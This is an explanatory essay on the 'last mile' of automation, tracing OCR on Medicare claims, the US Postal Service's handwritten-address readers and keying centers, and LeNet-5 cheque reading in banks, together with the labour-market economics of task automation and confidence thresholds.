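# The last mile of automation: image recognition, sentiment analysis and robot arms in enterprise work

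## Three meanings of the last mile, and how a task differs from a job

Offices, warehouses and factories moved most of their record-keeping onto computers in the second half of the twentieth century, but people still had to read handwritten forms, tell angry letters from friendly ones, spot cracked castings and lift unfamiliar objects out of bins, because computers could not. Some jobs consisted of little else. "The last mile of automation" is a common name for these remaining tasks. The main tools that firms have since applied to them are image recognition, sentiment analysis (software that judges whether a text is favourable or hostile) and robot arms.

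An insurance claim that arrives on paper illustrates the leftover steps. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, requires most suppliers to bill it electronically but lets some, including small ones, send paper. A wheelchair supplier that qualifies fills in a standard form and posts it to a private contractor. One such contractor, Noridian, scans the form and runs optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of text into text. Noridian's *Guidelines and Tips*, advice to suppliers last updated in 2025, suggests that the software depends heavily on how the form is prepared. The blank form is printed in red, which the scanner drops out so that only what the supplier added reaches the software. The supplier must use true black ink and capital letters in the Courier New typeface, with no characters touching and no two lines squeezed into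 the space of one. Handwritten claims take longer, and the software may misread them and enter invalid data.

The next steps require no vision. Contractors convert the text into an electronic claim file under the *Medicare Claims Processing Manual* (2022), the rulebook issued to them by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The record contains a "K" if a clerk typed the claim in and an "O" if OCR read it. Software then pads short numbers with zeros to fill their fields, checks for the necessary data, and returns claims that lack them. A programmer can write out each of these rules in full. Some claims also come with supporting papers, which the contractor scans. Examiners open these only when a claim triggers a check that requires them, and then someone has to read and understand a document that wasn't designed for a machine.

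These leftovers have not dwindled. Doctors and hospitals still send 45% of their prior-approval requests for medical services by phone, fax or post, according to AHIP (2025), the US health insurers' trade association. The figure comes from a survey of insurers, who want doctors and hospitals to spend more on modern systems. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the CAQH Index, a regular count of US health-care transactions, the share of claim attachments that medical practices send electronically fell from 32% to 24% (AJMC, 2026). Dental insurers still answer separate questions, in NADP's *Claims Metrics 2025* (2025), about how many electronic, scanned and hand-keyed claims they decide automatically. US law also deliberately delays payment of paper claims. Palmetto GBA's *Mandatory Electronic Submission of Medicare Claims* gives 14 days as the earliest payment date for an electronic claim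 and 29 for a paper one.

### One phrase, three uses

Here the last mile means the perceiving, sorting and handling that people still did after a firm had computerised the rest of a process. For the wheelchair claim, these steps are scanning, reading whatever the software cannot make out, and reading the supporting papers.

The anthropologist Mary Gray uses the phrase for the work that still needs people, which changes as automation advances. The Social Media Collective's *The paradox of automation's "last mile"* (2015) draws on nearly two years of her research with Siddharth Suri into piecework that programmers hand out online. It describes how engineers use people's answers to automate one problem, then turn to a new problem that needs people again. The workers who solved the old problem lose that work, and a market opens for solving the new one.

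In a third use, by Fleming, Li and Thompson (2024) in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, the last mile is the cost of fitting a general AI system to one firm's task. A model that recognises everyday objects may be available off the shelf, but a firm that wants it to grade flour still has to pay to adapt it, and a small firm may never earn that back. Business writers use the phrase similarly, as in HBS AI Institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing*, where it means the difficulty of spreading a successful pilot project across a whole company.

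An insurer could face all three kinds of last mile at once. It might employ a clerk to read the forms that OCR software cannot, hire online workers to label sample forms for the software's next version, and pay a large bill to adapt the software to its own paperwork. From here on, "last-mile work" refers only to the kind of work the clerk does.

### Tasks, jobs and the model of 2003

*The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Reading the amount on a claim form is a task. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do. A claims clerk's job may include reading forms, phoning suppliers about missing dates, correcting addresses and training a new colleague.

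The vocabulary goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which asks why firms that bought computers also hired more graduates. The paper starts from the fact that computers carry out stored instructions quickly and accurately. It defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and as non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to put them into code. It also separates manual tasks from cognitive ones, labels the non-routine cognitive tasks "analytic" and "interactive", and predicts what computers would do to each group.

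| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace much of the labour | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers make the workers more productive |
| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace much of the labour | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

The economics can be written as one formula for output, $Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$, where $L_R$ is labour in routine tasks, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is labour in non-routine tasks and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers are added together, so an employer can swap one for the other, and the pay for a unit of routine work must follow the price of the computing that would do it. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum. Its marginal product, the extra output from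 one more unit, is $\beta((L_R + C)/L_N)^{1-\beta}$, which rises with $C$. So when computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them, routine pay falls, non-routine work becomes more valuable, and workers who can move to non-routine work do so.

Autor and colleagues tested this on US employment from 1960 to 1998, using task scores from a government dictionary of occupations. They scored each kind of task on a scale where the 1960 average was 50. By 1998, non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, had risen to 62 and routine cognitive work had fallen to 44. Both shifts were larger in industries that computerised faster. The results for manual work were less clear. Routine manual work rose in the 1960s but ended at 49, about where it began. Non-routine manual work fell furthest, to 41, but it fell fastest in the 1960s, too early for computers to be the likely cause.

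In the model, almost half of the extra demand for graduates due to changing tasks came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, so a count of job titles would have missed it.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The 2003 paper classes picking and sorting as routine but deciphering the handwriting on a personal cheque as non-routine. These examples are hard to reconcile, because a person sorting letters has to decipher the handwriting on the envelopes. In a footnote, Autor and colleagues credit Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, with the general point that a machine does not have to be flexible if the employer controls its surroundings closely enough. For example, a machine can easily pick up a part that always arrives in the same position. Noridian applies the same principle when it requires suppliers to use black capitals. Whether a task is routine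 therefore depends partly on how much preparation someone is willing to do beforehand.

Where nobody can tidy up, automation faces the difficulty that the philosopher Michael Polanyi described in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." Most adults can read a badly written 7 but cannot fully explain how. If a programmer asks, they will mention a bar across the top and a slanting stroke, but those rules fail on the next 7, which has lost its bar or run into the digit beside it. David Autor later called this obstacle to automation "Polanyi's paradox." John Danaher, in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), points out that it is a constraint on what is easy to automate, not a contradiction.

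Danaher takes from Autor two ways around the constraint, which are to control the environment and to use machine learning. To build a digit reader by machine learning, engineers collect many images of handwritten digits and have people label each with the right answer. The program uses a large set of adjustable numbers to guess the digit in each image. A training procedure compares the guess with the label and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the mistake. It repeats this over the whole collection until the guesses are good on images that were not used in training. This avoids Polanyi's obstacle because people only have to label the images that show a 7, without stating the rule for recognizing one.

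In 2003 Autor and colleagues wrote that software of this kind, including neural networks, had played little part in the computer revolution. As it spread, reading and recognition stopped being tasks that only people could do. They did not become routine in the 2003 sense, because nobody can write out the rules a trained network follows as one can the rule for padding a number with zeros. The fact that nobody can state the rules for a task therefore no longer means that a person has to do it.

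A decade later, Autor was not much impressed with the results. In a passage that Danaher quotes, he calls the tools "uncannily accurate at times; typically only so-so; and occasionally unfathomable". His example is Watson, the IBM program that beat champion players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities in the same match. Autor also reports that some researchers suspect machine learning will be right on average but miss many of the exceptions that matter most. Danaher replies that it is risky to infer permanent limits from the current state of a fast-improving technology, and that the two ways round Polanyi's constraint can be combined by simplifying the setting and then training the machine on data from it. Danaher's view of the pace of improvement has held up better than Autor's. The worry about exceptions is harder to dismiss, because a firm that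 uses such a system has to decide which of its answers to accept.

### What a threshold trades

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as the ten digits, or "complaint" and "not a complaint". Most classifiers also score each answer, and a high score is supposed to mean a low chance of error. The firm chooses a confidence threshold, and the system passes any case that scores below it to a person instead of answering. These cases, which the automatic process cannot finish, are called exceptions. The rejection rate is the share of cases that the system passes to a person. The error rate is the share of all cases in which the system gives a wrong answer and the firm accepts it.

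Suppose a classifier reads the amount on each of 1,000 claim forms and gets 44 wrong, and people make no mistakes on the forms sent to them. These numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Forms that people read | Rejection rate | Wrong amounts accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 44 | 4.4% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 2% | 30 | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 30% | 2 | 0.2% |

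With each higher threshold in the table, people have to read more forms for each additional mistake they catch. They catch 14 mistakes in the first 20 forms. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 means reading 200 more forms to catch eight more mistakes, since the machine had the other 192 right. The trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive reported that around 2012 a claim cost 99 cents if the insurer decided it automatically and $3.99 if it was delayed; delayed claims often needed manual work. At $3 extra per form, reading the 200 forms would cost $600, or $75 per mistake caught. An insurer might pay that to avoid a wrong payment of $5,000, but not one of $10. People would catch the last two mistakes only by reading every form, because the classifier gave those wrong answers very high scores.

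An error rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all forms or only the accepted ones. At the 0.99 threshold, the system accepted 700 forms and got two wrong, which is nearly 0.3% of accepted forms but 0.2% of all forms. The gap widens as the rejection rate rises.

At the 0.90 threshold the machine does nine-tenths of the reading, but the effect on jobs depends on how much of the clerks' time goes to reading. If the clerks did nothing but read amounts, the insurer could manage with a tenth of them. But if each clerk spent an hour a day reading amounts and the rest on the phone to suppliers, the machine would free most of that hour, and whether anyone's post disappeared would depend on how many clerks there were and how easily the employer could regroup the remaining work. Fleming, Li and Thompson give the example of a bakery, where checking the quality of food is roughly 6% of a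 baker's tasks. In a shop with five bakers, a camera that took over all the checking would free about three-tenths of one baker's time, and the shop would still need all five. In an industrial bakery with 500 bakers, it would free the equivalent of 30.

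## Reading handwritten addresses on mail, 1965 to 2026

The US Postal Service has used machines to read addresses for about sixty years. For more than thirty of those years, it has also employed people to read the addresses the machines reject. Its published figures show how the rejection rate fell and what happened to those people.

Machines sorted mail with printed addresses before they could sort handwritten mail. Srihari and Setlur's *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service* dates the first of these machines to the mid-1960s, but people still did most of the reading. The five-digit ZIP code, introduced in 1963, identified a post office. An operator at a sorting machine typed in the code on each letter. At the destination, another operator, who had memorised the streets and house numbers on each carrier's route, divided the letters among the carriers.

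In 1982 the Postal Service began installing optical character readers, which read a printed ZIP code and sprayed a barcode on the envelope so that simpler machines could do the later sorting. The early models read only the line with the ZIP code. To sort mail more finely than by post office, they needed four more digits, which the Service added to the code in 1983 but few businesses printed. *Postal Service* (1995), a briefing by GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that the Service decided in 1985 to switch to readers that took in up to five lines of a printed address and could work out the full code from them. In 1993 the Service added two digits from the house number to the barcode so that machines could put letters in the order a carrier delivers them. Even then, the readers rejected about half of the letters and could not read handwriting.

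### From envelope to barcode

The Postal Service set rejected letters aside and sent pictures of them to a second computer, the remote computer reader. USPS's *Additional Remote Computer Read (RCR) Decision Analysis Requests* (1991), a collection of investment proposals that runs to 1998, describes the process. One machine turns envelopes the same way up, cancels the stamps and photographs handwritten addresses. The ordinary reader photographs the printed addresses it cannot read. Both machines put an identification code on the back of the envelope. The ordinary reader has about 180 milliseconds for each letter, but the remote reader can take longer and try several methods in turn.

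The software first has to find the address among the other marks on the envelope, such as the return address, the stamp and any dirt. It then splits the address into a line with the city, state and ZIP code and a line with the street, according to Parascript, which supplies handwriting software. Finally, it cuts the ZIP code into digits and guesses each one. This task suits neural networks of the kind that banks came to use to read cheques.

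Reading an address one character at a time is not accurate enough. If the software gets each digit right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it reads all five digits of a ZIP code correctly only 77% of the time, since $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. With the same accuracy per letter, it reads a ten-letter street name correctly about 60% of the time.

The Postal Service's address directory lets the software identify many street names it cannot fully read. In a made-up example, the software has read the ZIP code and the house number 123, and the directory lists nine streets in that ZIP code with a number 123. The software scores how well the handwriting matches each of the nine names and accepts the best match if its score is above the confidence threshold. It does not have to read every letter, because a name with three illegible letters may still resemble only one of the nine. The directory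 also exposes some mistakes. If the city and ZIP code do not match, either the software misread one of them or the sender wrote one incorrectly.

L. O'Gorman, who introduced Srihari and Setlur's article, wrote that mail suited this technology because addresses have a well-defined syntax and because the volume of mail made even small improvements valuable. Medicare's contractors could tell suppliers to use black capitals. The Postal Service could not do the same with people writing to their relatives, but it had a list of nearly all valid addresses. Even with the list, a neatly written 123 Main St may match both 123 Main St N and 123 Main St S.

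Once the software accepts an address, the computer stores the full code under the letter's identification number. In the early version, staff ran the letters through a sorter again about half an hour later. The sorter read the number on the back, looked up the result and sprayed the barcode on the front. The remote reader later became fast enough to finish in under two-tenths of a second, while the letter was still moving, according to an article in Mailing Systems Technology by Brian Tanton of Lockheed Martin, which supplied the reader.

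If the software fails, the picture goes to a remote encoding center, which may be hundreds of miles away. A worker there, known as a keyer, types enough of the address for the computer to find the code. Often the software has already read part of the address. In tests in 1992 and 1993, the remote reader finished 15% of the pictures it received and partly read another 46%. USPS calculated that, together, these reduced keying by about a quarter.

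### What the read rates cover

The Postal Service now quotes a rate of 99%. *The first and last of its kind* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2016) gives that rate for letters and 80% for packages, while *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (USPS, 2024) gives 99% for addresses in general. None of these rates is specific to handwriting. In 1997 Americans sent 14.8 billion handwritten letters, roughly an eighth of the letter mail, and much of the rest came from businesses that had already printed a barcode on it.

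Rates for handwriting alone are lower, and the figures end in the mid-2000s. An undated item in Tech Monitor gives 86%. John Buck of Parascript, also writing in Mailing Systems Technology, gives 88%, and Tanton gives 89%. Buck and Tanton both worked for companies that sold the technology, but their figures for the 1990s are close to the Postal Service's own.

| Period | Share read | What the figure covers |
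|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2% | Handwritten addresses, remote reader |
| 1995 | 35% | Printed addresses, remote reader |
| Late 1997 to early 1998 | 23% to 25% | Handwritten addresses, remote reader |
| 1998 | 52% | Handwritten addresses, remote reader |
| 2004 | 90% | All addresses, remote reader |
| Mid-2000s | 86% to 89% | Handwritten addresses, remote reader |
| 2015 | 99% | All letters |
| 2024 | About 99% | All addresses |

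The 99% figure may also be a little high for some places. In July 2025, machines at the Salt Lake City sorting plant couldn't read about 75,000 of three million letters a day, or 2.5%, according to a CBS News report that Postal Times reposted as *When the USPS can’t decipher bad handwriting*.

In 1991 prototypes worked out the five-digit ZIP code for over 35% of handwritten letters, but the readers that the Service installed recognised fewer than 2% of handwritten addresses. Part of the gap may be because the two figures measure different tasks, since identifying the post office is easier than identifying the house. By early 1995 the Service had concluded that no major breakthrough in character recognition was imminent, and GAO reported that the Service would rely on keyers "more than planned and for much longer than planned".

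Srihari's group at the University at Buffalo wrote software to read handwritten addresses, and the Postal Service first used it in Tampa in 1996. By October 1997 every remote reader had it, and the read rate for handwriting had risen from under 2% to about 25%. The Service then offered Lockheed Martin a contract that tied the company's pay to the improvement it could demonstrate. Lockheed Martin brought in Parascript, and the rate passed 50% within the year.

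A supplier paid for each extra address read could earn more by lowering the confidence threshold and letting the software guess, so the contract ruled out any rise in the error rate. Measuring errors is expensive because someone has to establish the right answer for each test image. In *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju proposed a test set of one million handwritten images from at least 120 sites, with people finding the correct code for 100,000 of them. They had also built a tool with which two people code the same image and a third settles any disagreement. The people and the software have to use directories of the same date, or a new street will be counted as an error.

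Neither the Postal Service nor its suppliers gave an error rate alongside the read rates in the table. A read rate of 89% is much less impressive if one address in twenty is wrong than if one in a thousand is. The closest thing to an error figure is a promise from about 2001 that the next upgrade would cut errors by up to half.

### What each method costs

That promise comes from a press release in which USPS also said that sorting 1,000 letters cost more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine. The machine therefore saves about five cents a letter. In the 1998 investment proposal, sorting by hand cost only about eight times as much as sorting by machine.

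A letter that needs a keyer costs more to sort than one a machine can read, but less than one sorted by hand. GAO's *Postal Service* (September 1995), a second report with the same main title, found that the Service's own centers spent $28.18 per 1,000 images. Adding the $5 for machine sorting gives about $33, which is $22 less than sorting the letters by hand. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years, but it explains why a programme to automate reading involved hiring tens of thousands of readers. After one person typed an address, other people did not have to read the envelope at each later stage.

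The 1998 proposal contains enough detail to check what better software was worth. Of the year's handwritten letters, 13.1 billion would reach the remote reader. Raising the read rate by 25 percentage points would take 3.3 billion images away from the keyers, who got through 604 in each paid hour at an average cost of $17.36 an hour:

$$\frac{13.1\ \text{billion} \times 0.25}{604} \times \$17.36 \approx \$94\ \text{million a year}$$

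The Service assumed it would collect 95% of this, which gives the $89 million a year in its proposal. It asked for up to $187.5 million for the upgrade, which it would recover in a little over two years.

Expected savings had not always materialised. GAO reported that the whole automation programme was expected to save $41 million in 1994, less than a tenth of one percent of the Postal Service's operating expenses. Machines were by then putting letters in delivery order for about 50,000 routes, but on a third of those routes carriers sorted the letters again by hand. Inspectors attributed the lack of savings partly to the small number of letters that arrived in order and partly to carriers' distrust of the machines' accuracy.

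### The keyers

The Postal Service decided in 1991 to hire contractors for keying, partly because it expected better software to end the work. The unions for clerks and carriers objected, and an arbitrator ruled that the Service had to offer the jobs to its existing employees first. In November 1993 the Service agreed with the clerks' union to keep the work in-house, with permanent staff working 30% of the hours and "transitional" employees working the other 70%. Transitional employees earned $9.74 an hour with few benefits, while permanent keyers started at $11.44. The transitional posts made the work cheap enough to justify the investment, and they would be easy to cut when the software improved.

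In a 1994 plan for 120 of the systems, USPS expected to need about 15,200 fewer work-years from clerks and mail processors and several thousand fewer from carriers, but to add more than 20,000 work-years of keying. Net employment would rise by between 267 and 2,964 work-years, depending on how much time the carriers saved. USPS would still save money, because much of this automation in its first years moved the reading of addresses from clerks to lower-paid keyers.

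The keyers' job is narrow and closely measured. The 1993 agreement required 7,150 keystrokes an hour at 98% accuracy, and Cheryl Robertson, who joined the Salt Lake City center in 2001, gives the same speed as the benchmark for trained keyers. They work in silence and have about four seconds for each address. The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' magazine, reports that supervisors test them twice a week, and that many stay for decades and often like not dealing with customers. For almost a month before Christmas in 2015, many worked twelve hours a day, six days a week.

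The number of centers peaked at 55 in the late 1990s. The Postal Record puts the number of keyers at about 32,000, while the 1998 proposal counts over 25,000 employees in 54 centers.

| Year | Centers open | Images keyed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 1998 | 54 or 55 | 19 billion a year | 25,000 to 32,000 |
| 2004 | 15 by about 2006 | 6 billion a year | no figure |
| 2015 | 1 | 2 billion a year | over 1,600 |
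| 2022 | 1 | 3 million a day | about 870 keyers |
| 2024 | 1 | 2.3 million a day | over 730 |
| 2025 | 1 | about 1 billion a year | no figure |

Ryan Bullock, the center's operations manager, gave the 2025 figure to CBS News, as quoted in Postal Times' *Inside secretive USPS facility where workers sit in silence*. It works out to about 2.7 million a day, slightly more than in 2024, though Bullock was using round numbers.

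Sources disagree about how much mail keyers handled in the 1990s. The Salt Lake Tribune reports 19 billion images for 1997, but Srihari and Setlur give 24 billion pieces a year in 1996. The lower number is more consistent with the centers' budget. They cost nearly $600 million a year, and GAO estimated that keying with the agreed mix of staff would cost $30.33 per thousand images, which implies just under 20 billion images a year. The higher figure is close to the 23 billion that GAO had projected for the finished network, so it may have begun as a forecast.

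Better reading can account for most of the fall up to the mid-2000s. If 13.1 billion handwritten letters a year had kept arriving at the remote readers, raising the read rate from 25% to 89% would have cut the number left for keyers from 9.8 billion to 1.4 billion. The cause is less clear for the later years. USPS cites both better software and a big decline in handwritten letters, and the published rates don't separate their effects. Suppose the machines read every printed address and 90% of handwritten ones. If handwriting then shrinks from a fifth of the mail to a twentieth, the share of all addresses they can read rises from 98% to 99.5%, even though the software is no better. Some of the rise to 99% probably happened this way.

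### Why one center is still open

When the first center opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, the local paper reported that it was expected to operate for ten years. It was still operating in 2025, and it has been the only center since the one in Wichita, Kansas, closed in 2013.

The Salt Lake City center survived partly by taking on harder work from centers that closed, including change-of-address forms. It also handles large envelopes, customs declarations and parcels. Parcels matter because machines have had more trouble with them than with letters. A change in the computer system also helped. In the early years each terminal handled mail for one city, and supervisors sent keyers running from the Salt Lake City desks to the Albuquerque desks when the work piled up. Now any keyer can take an image from anywhere in the country, so one office can serve every sorting plant. The keyers have also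 labelled images for training AI, the kind of work Mary Gray meant when she described people helping to automate their own tasks.

Some of the addresses that reach the keyers can't be worked out from the alphabet and the directory alone. People abroad put the lines of an address in the wrong order. Printers break a house number across two lines, and children write to "Grandma". One envelope had a ZIP code and a description of a yellow house across from the gas station. The keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping someone there would know the house.

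The Postal Service could in principle shift part of this work to the public. Barbara Batin, the center's manager, told The Postal Record that Canada Post officials once came to study the method but chose instead to require customers to print their addresses. Batin doubts that the US service will do the same.

Replacing the keyers would not save much money either. Buck pointed out in the mid-2000s that once machines read most of the mail, automating the rest saves far less than the earlier steps did. At 2.3 million images a day and the 1995 cost of $28.18 per thousand, all the remaining keying would cost about $24 million a year, or perhaps twice that after inflation. By comparison, a single software upgrade in 1998 was expected to save $89 million.

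## Reading cheques in banks, 1989 to 2010

Banks, like the Postal Service, first made the paper easier for machines to read. In the early 1950s Bank of America introduced cheques with the bank and account numbers printed along the bottom in magnetic ink, so that machines could sort them. The bank could not preprint the amount, which the customer filled in later, so for the next forty years clerks read it on each cheque and typed it in.

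In one way, a cheque amount is harder for software to read than an address. The Postal Service's directory rules out most misreadings of a street name, but $45 and $48 are both valid amounts, so the software has to read every digit correctly.

### LeNet-5

In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten ZIP code digits. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a later version, LeNet-5, and the cheque reader that used it.

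LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, a neural network that tests every part of an image for the same small patterns. Its input is a 32-by-32-pixel picture of one character. The first layer uses a five-by-five grid of adjustable numbers, called weights. The program lays this grid over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the results plus one more adjustable number. A high total means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, which might be an edge or the end of a stroke. The program moves the grid along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The totals form a 28-by-28 grid, called a feature map, which records where in the picture the pattern occurs. The first layer does this with six different sets of weights, producing six feature maps.

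Reusing the weights keeps the network small, so it needs fewer training examples. The first layer has only $6 \times (25 + 1) = 156$ adjustable numbers, whereas connecting all 1,024 pixels separately to 100 units would take more than 100,000. Once the weights can detect the end of a stroke in one corner of the picture, they can detect it anywhere, so it matters less if the character is off-centre.

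The second layer averages blocks of four numbers, which shrinks each map to 14 by 14 and deliberately blurs exact positions. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a 7, which has a stroke end at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and another stroke end lower down. The exact positions of these features vary between writers, but their rough arrangement does not. The third layer combines the maps to detect larger patterns, and the fourth blurs again. Further layers reduce the result to 84 numbers. The last layer compares these with a stored 7-by-12-pixel drawing of each character and gives each character a penalty that grows with the mismatch. The drawings of the letter O and the digit 0 are similar, so a plain circle gets similar penalties for both, and a later stage can choose between them.

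Engineers had previously designed pattern detectors by hand and had to start again for each new problem. In LeNet-5, training sets the detectors' weights instead. Much larger networks of the same family became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012.

### From a picture of a cheque to an amount

The cheque reader first has to find the amount. It is in a standard place on many personal cheques, but companies lay out their cheques differently, and even a person can have trouble telling the amount from the cheque number, the date or a "not to exceed" limit. The software picks out several rectangles that might contain the amount, gives each a penalty based on features such as its position and size, and chooses between them later.

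Next, the software cuts the ink in each rectangle into pieces. In one method, it drops lines from the top of the rectangle. A line that hits ink follows the edge downwards and cuts straight through if it gets stuck in a dip. This can separate two zeros that touch. Some of the cuts will be wrong, so the software keeps every way of grouping neighbouring pieces into characters. LeNet-5 then scores each group against 95 printable characters and a "rubbish" class for marks that are not characters.

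Suppose a customer writes 45 and the software cuts the 4 into two strokes, leaving three pieces of ink. The penalties in this table are invented.

| Reading | Penalties for each character | Total | Valid amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L15 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| 45 | 0.5 + 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 115 | 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 48 | 0.5 + 2.6 | 3.1 | Yes |

L15 has the lowest total, but the software discards it because it breaks the grammar, a set of rules for what an amount can look like. The best remaining reading is 45. In the real system, the total also includes the penalties for the rectangle and the cuts, so the software locates the amount, divides it into characters and identifies them in a single choice.

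The total is a poor guide to how far to trust the answer, because a long amount collects more penalties than a short one. A better guide is how far the winner is ahead of its rivals. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, calculate this by turning each total into a weight that shrinks as the penalty grows, then dividing the winner's weight by the sum for all valid readings:

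$$\text{confidence} = \frac{e^{-0.6}}{e^{-0.6} + e^{-2.1} + e^{-3.1}} \approx 0.77$$

If the bank had set its confidence threshold at 0.9, a person would have had to read this cheque, even though the software had the right answer.

### Why reading half the cheques was enough

According to LeCun and colleagues, the bank considered automatic reading economic once the software read just 50% of cheques correctly and got 1% wrong, leaving 49% for human operators. At that standard, about one in fifty of the cheques the software accepted would be misread.

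Le Cun and colleagues reported exactly these figures for a representative mixture of business cheques, mostly printed, and personal cheques, mostly handwritten. The 1998 paper's better results come from an easier test, on 646 business cheques that the software had classed as machine-printed rather than handwritten. The new system read 82% of these correctly and rejected 17%, while its predecessor read 68% correctly and rejected 31%. Both got 1% wrong.

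At those rates, 10,000 cheques would divide as follows.

| System and type of cheque | Read correctly | Sent to operators | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, printed business cheques | 6,800 | 3,100 | 100 |
| New system, printed business cheques | 8,200 | 1,700 | 100 |
| New design, printed and handwritten mixture | 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 |

Out of every 10,000 printed cheques, the number operators must handle falls by 45%, from 3,100 to 1,700, while errors stay at 100. The fall in rejections is convincing because it amounts to about 90 of the 646 test cheques. The error rate is much less certain, since 1% of 646 is only six or seven cheques, and the true rate could easily be half or double the measured one.

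LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a bigger network with more training data, better use of the grammar, and a design that made the system easier to adjust. Their paper mainly proposed training all the stages together on whole cheques labelled only with the correct amount, so that nobody would have to mark up individual characters. On this task they used that method for just a small subset of the adjustable numbers, and say it made only a minor difference.

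NCR, a supplier of bank equipment, built the cheque reader into its machines, and banks began using it in June 1996. The 1998 paper gives the reader's workload as millions of cheques a month in one passage and millions a day in another.

### Two floors of one bank

Having a machine read half the cheques does not cut the staff by half. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied what happened when one of the twenty largest US banks, which they call Cabot Bank, introduced cheque imaging and OCR in 1994. Over 15 months from April 1998, they held 25 interviews with workers, supervisors and managers, and they watched each of two departments for about ten hours. They also obtained the bank's pay and productivity records. They had no independent check on the productivity figures and studied only one bank, but their study shows who did what in more detail than national statistics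 can.

The downstairs department processed deposits. Before 1994 a "proof machine operator" took a bundle of cheques from, say, a supermarket, removed the staples, turned the cheques the same way, typed in the amounts and checked that they added up to the total on the deposit slip. If they didn't, the same operator looked for the mistake. With imaging, a camera photographed each cheque and OCR software tried to read the amount. By 1999 it could read about 57% of cheques. A fast keyer looked at the digits on the others. If the digits were unclear, a slower keyer looked at the whole cheque and compared them with the amount in words.

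The bank adjusted the software to minimise the total cost of processing rather than to read as many cheques as possible. Accepting a wrong amount was particularly expensive because employees then had to trace and correct it.

| Work | Staff per million cheques, 1988 | Staff per million cheques, 1998 | Hourly pay in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the steps together (proof machine operators) | 67 | none | |
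| Removing staples and turning cheques | | 16 | $9.51 |
| Typing amounts the software could not read | | 15 | $10 plus bonuses |
| Finding why deposits did not add up | | 22 | $11.00 |
| Total | 67 | 53 | |

Staff per million cheques fell by about a fifth, from 67 to 53. Better OCR could reduce the number of keyers further, but even perfect OCR would leave 38 of those 53 jobs, because those workers removed staples or traced discrepancies. Nobody lost their job through these changes. Cabot was buying other banks, and its nightly volume grew from 1 million to 2.8 million cheques, so the department grew from 67 workers to 148. At the old rate it would have needed about 188.

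The jobs also became narrower. Autor and colleagues suspect that one operator used to do everything because carrying paper from desk to desk was expensive. Once any employee could call up an image of the cheque, it was cheaper for each person to specialise. The best keyers earned $13.50 an hour with bonuses, compared with an inflation-adjusted average of $10.03 for the earlier proof machine operators.

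Upstairs, another department dealt with the roughly 3% of cheques that were exceptions, such as overdrafts, requests to stop payment and large cheques that needed their signatures verified. A different group of clerks handled each kind of problem, which worked badly when one cheque had several problems. A customer short of money might write some cheques and then ask the bank to stop them. One large cheque could then go to three clerks, each of whom had to find it in a box of paper and knew about only part of the problem. The bank might wrongly charge the customer both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee, and no single clerk could resolve the mistake.

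The vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", and managers asked the clerks what irritated them. The clerks suggested dividing the work by customer account, so that one person would handle every problem on an account. The bank began doing this before the imaging system was ready. The number of people needed to handle 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530, which surprised the managers. Imaging then ended most of the searching through boxes, and the number fell to 470, so two-thirds of the total reduction came from rearranging the work.

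That split may understate the technology's role. The managers had planned the new arrangement with imaging in mind, and Autor and colleagues think it may have become compelling only because imaging was coming. But some banks bought imaging and kept their jobs narrow, so the technology did not force the change.

The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account of the study by the same economists, suggests why the two floors changed in opposite ways. A clerk who knows about a stop-payment request can deal better with an overdraft on the same account, but removing staples does not help anyone read the next cheque. Upstairs managers also cared more about customer service and about making the jobs interesting. Average pay upstairs was $13.50 an hour in 1998, compared with $10.64 before the change, though the earlier figure leaves out the fifth of staff in more independent roles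 and so exaggerates the rise. The department lost 180 posts through normal turnover, nearly all held by people whose education had ended with high school, and began recruiting college graduates.

### A law that removed the paper

After photographing a cheque and recording its amount, Cabot still had to send the paper to the bank that would pay it. US commercial law entitled the paying bank to the original unless it agreed otherwise, so a bank that wanted to send images instead needed agreements with nearly every bank it dealt with. Many paying banks and their corporate customers did not want to agree, because they could keep using the money while the paper travelled. Two-thirds of Cabot's own customers also chose to get their old cheques back each month, which meant more sorting and packing.

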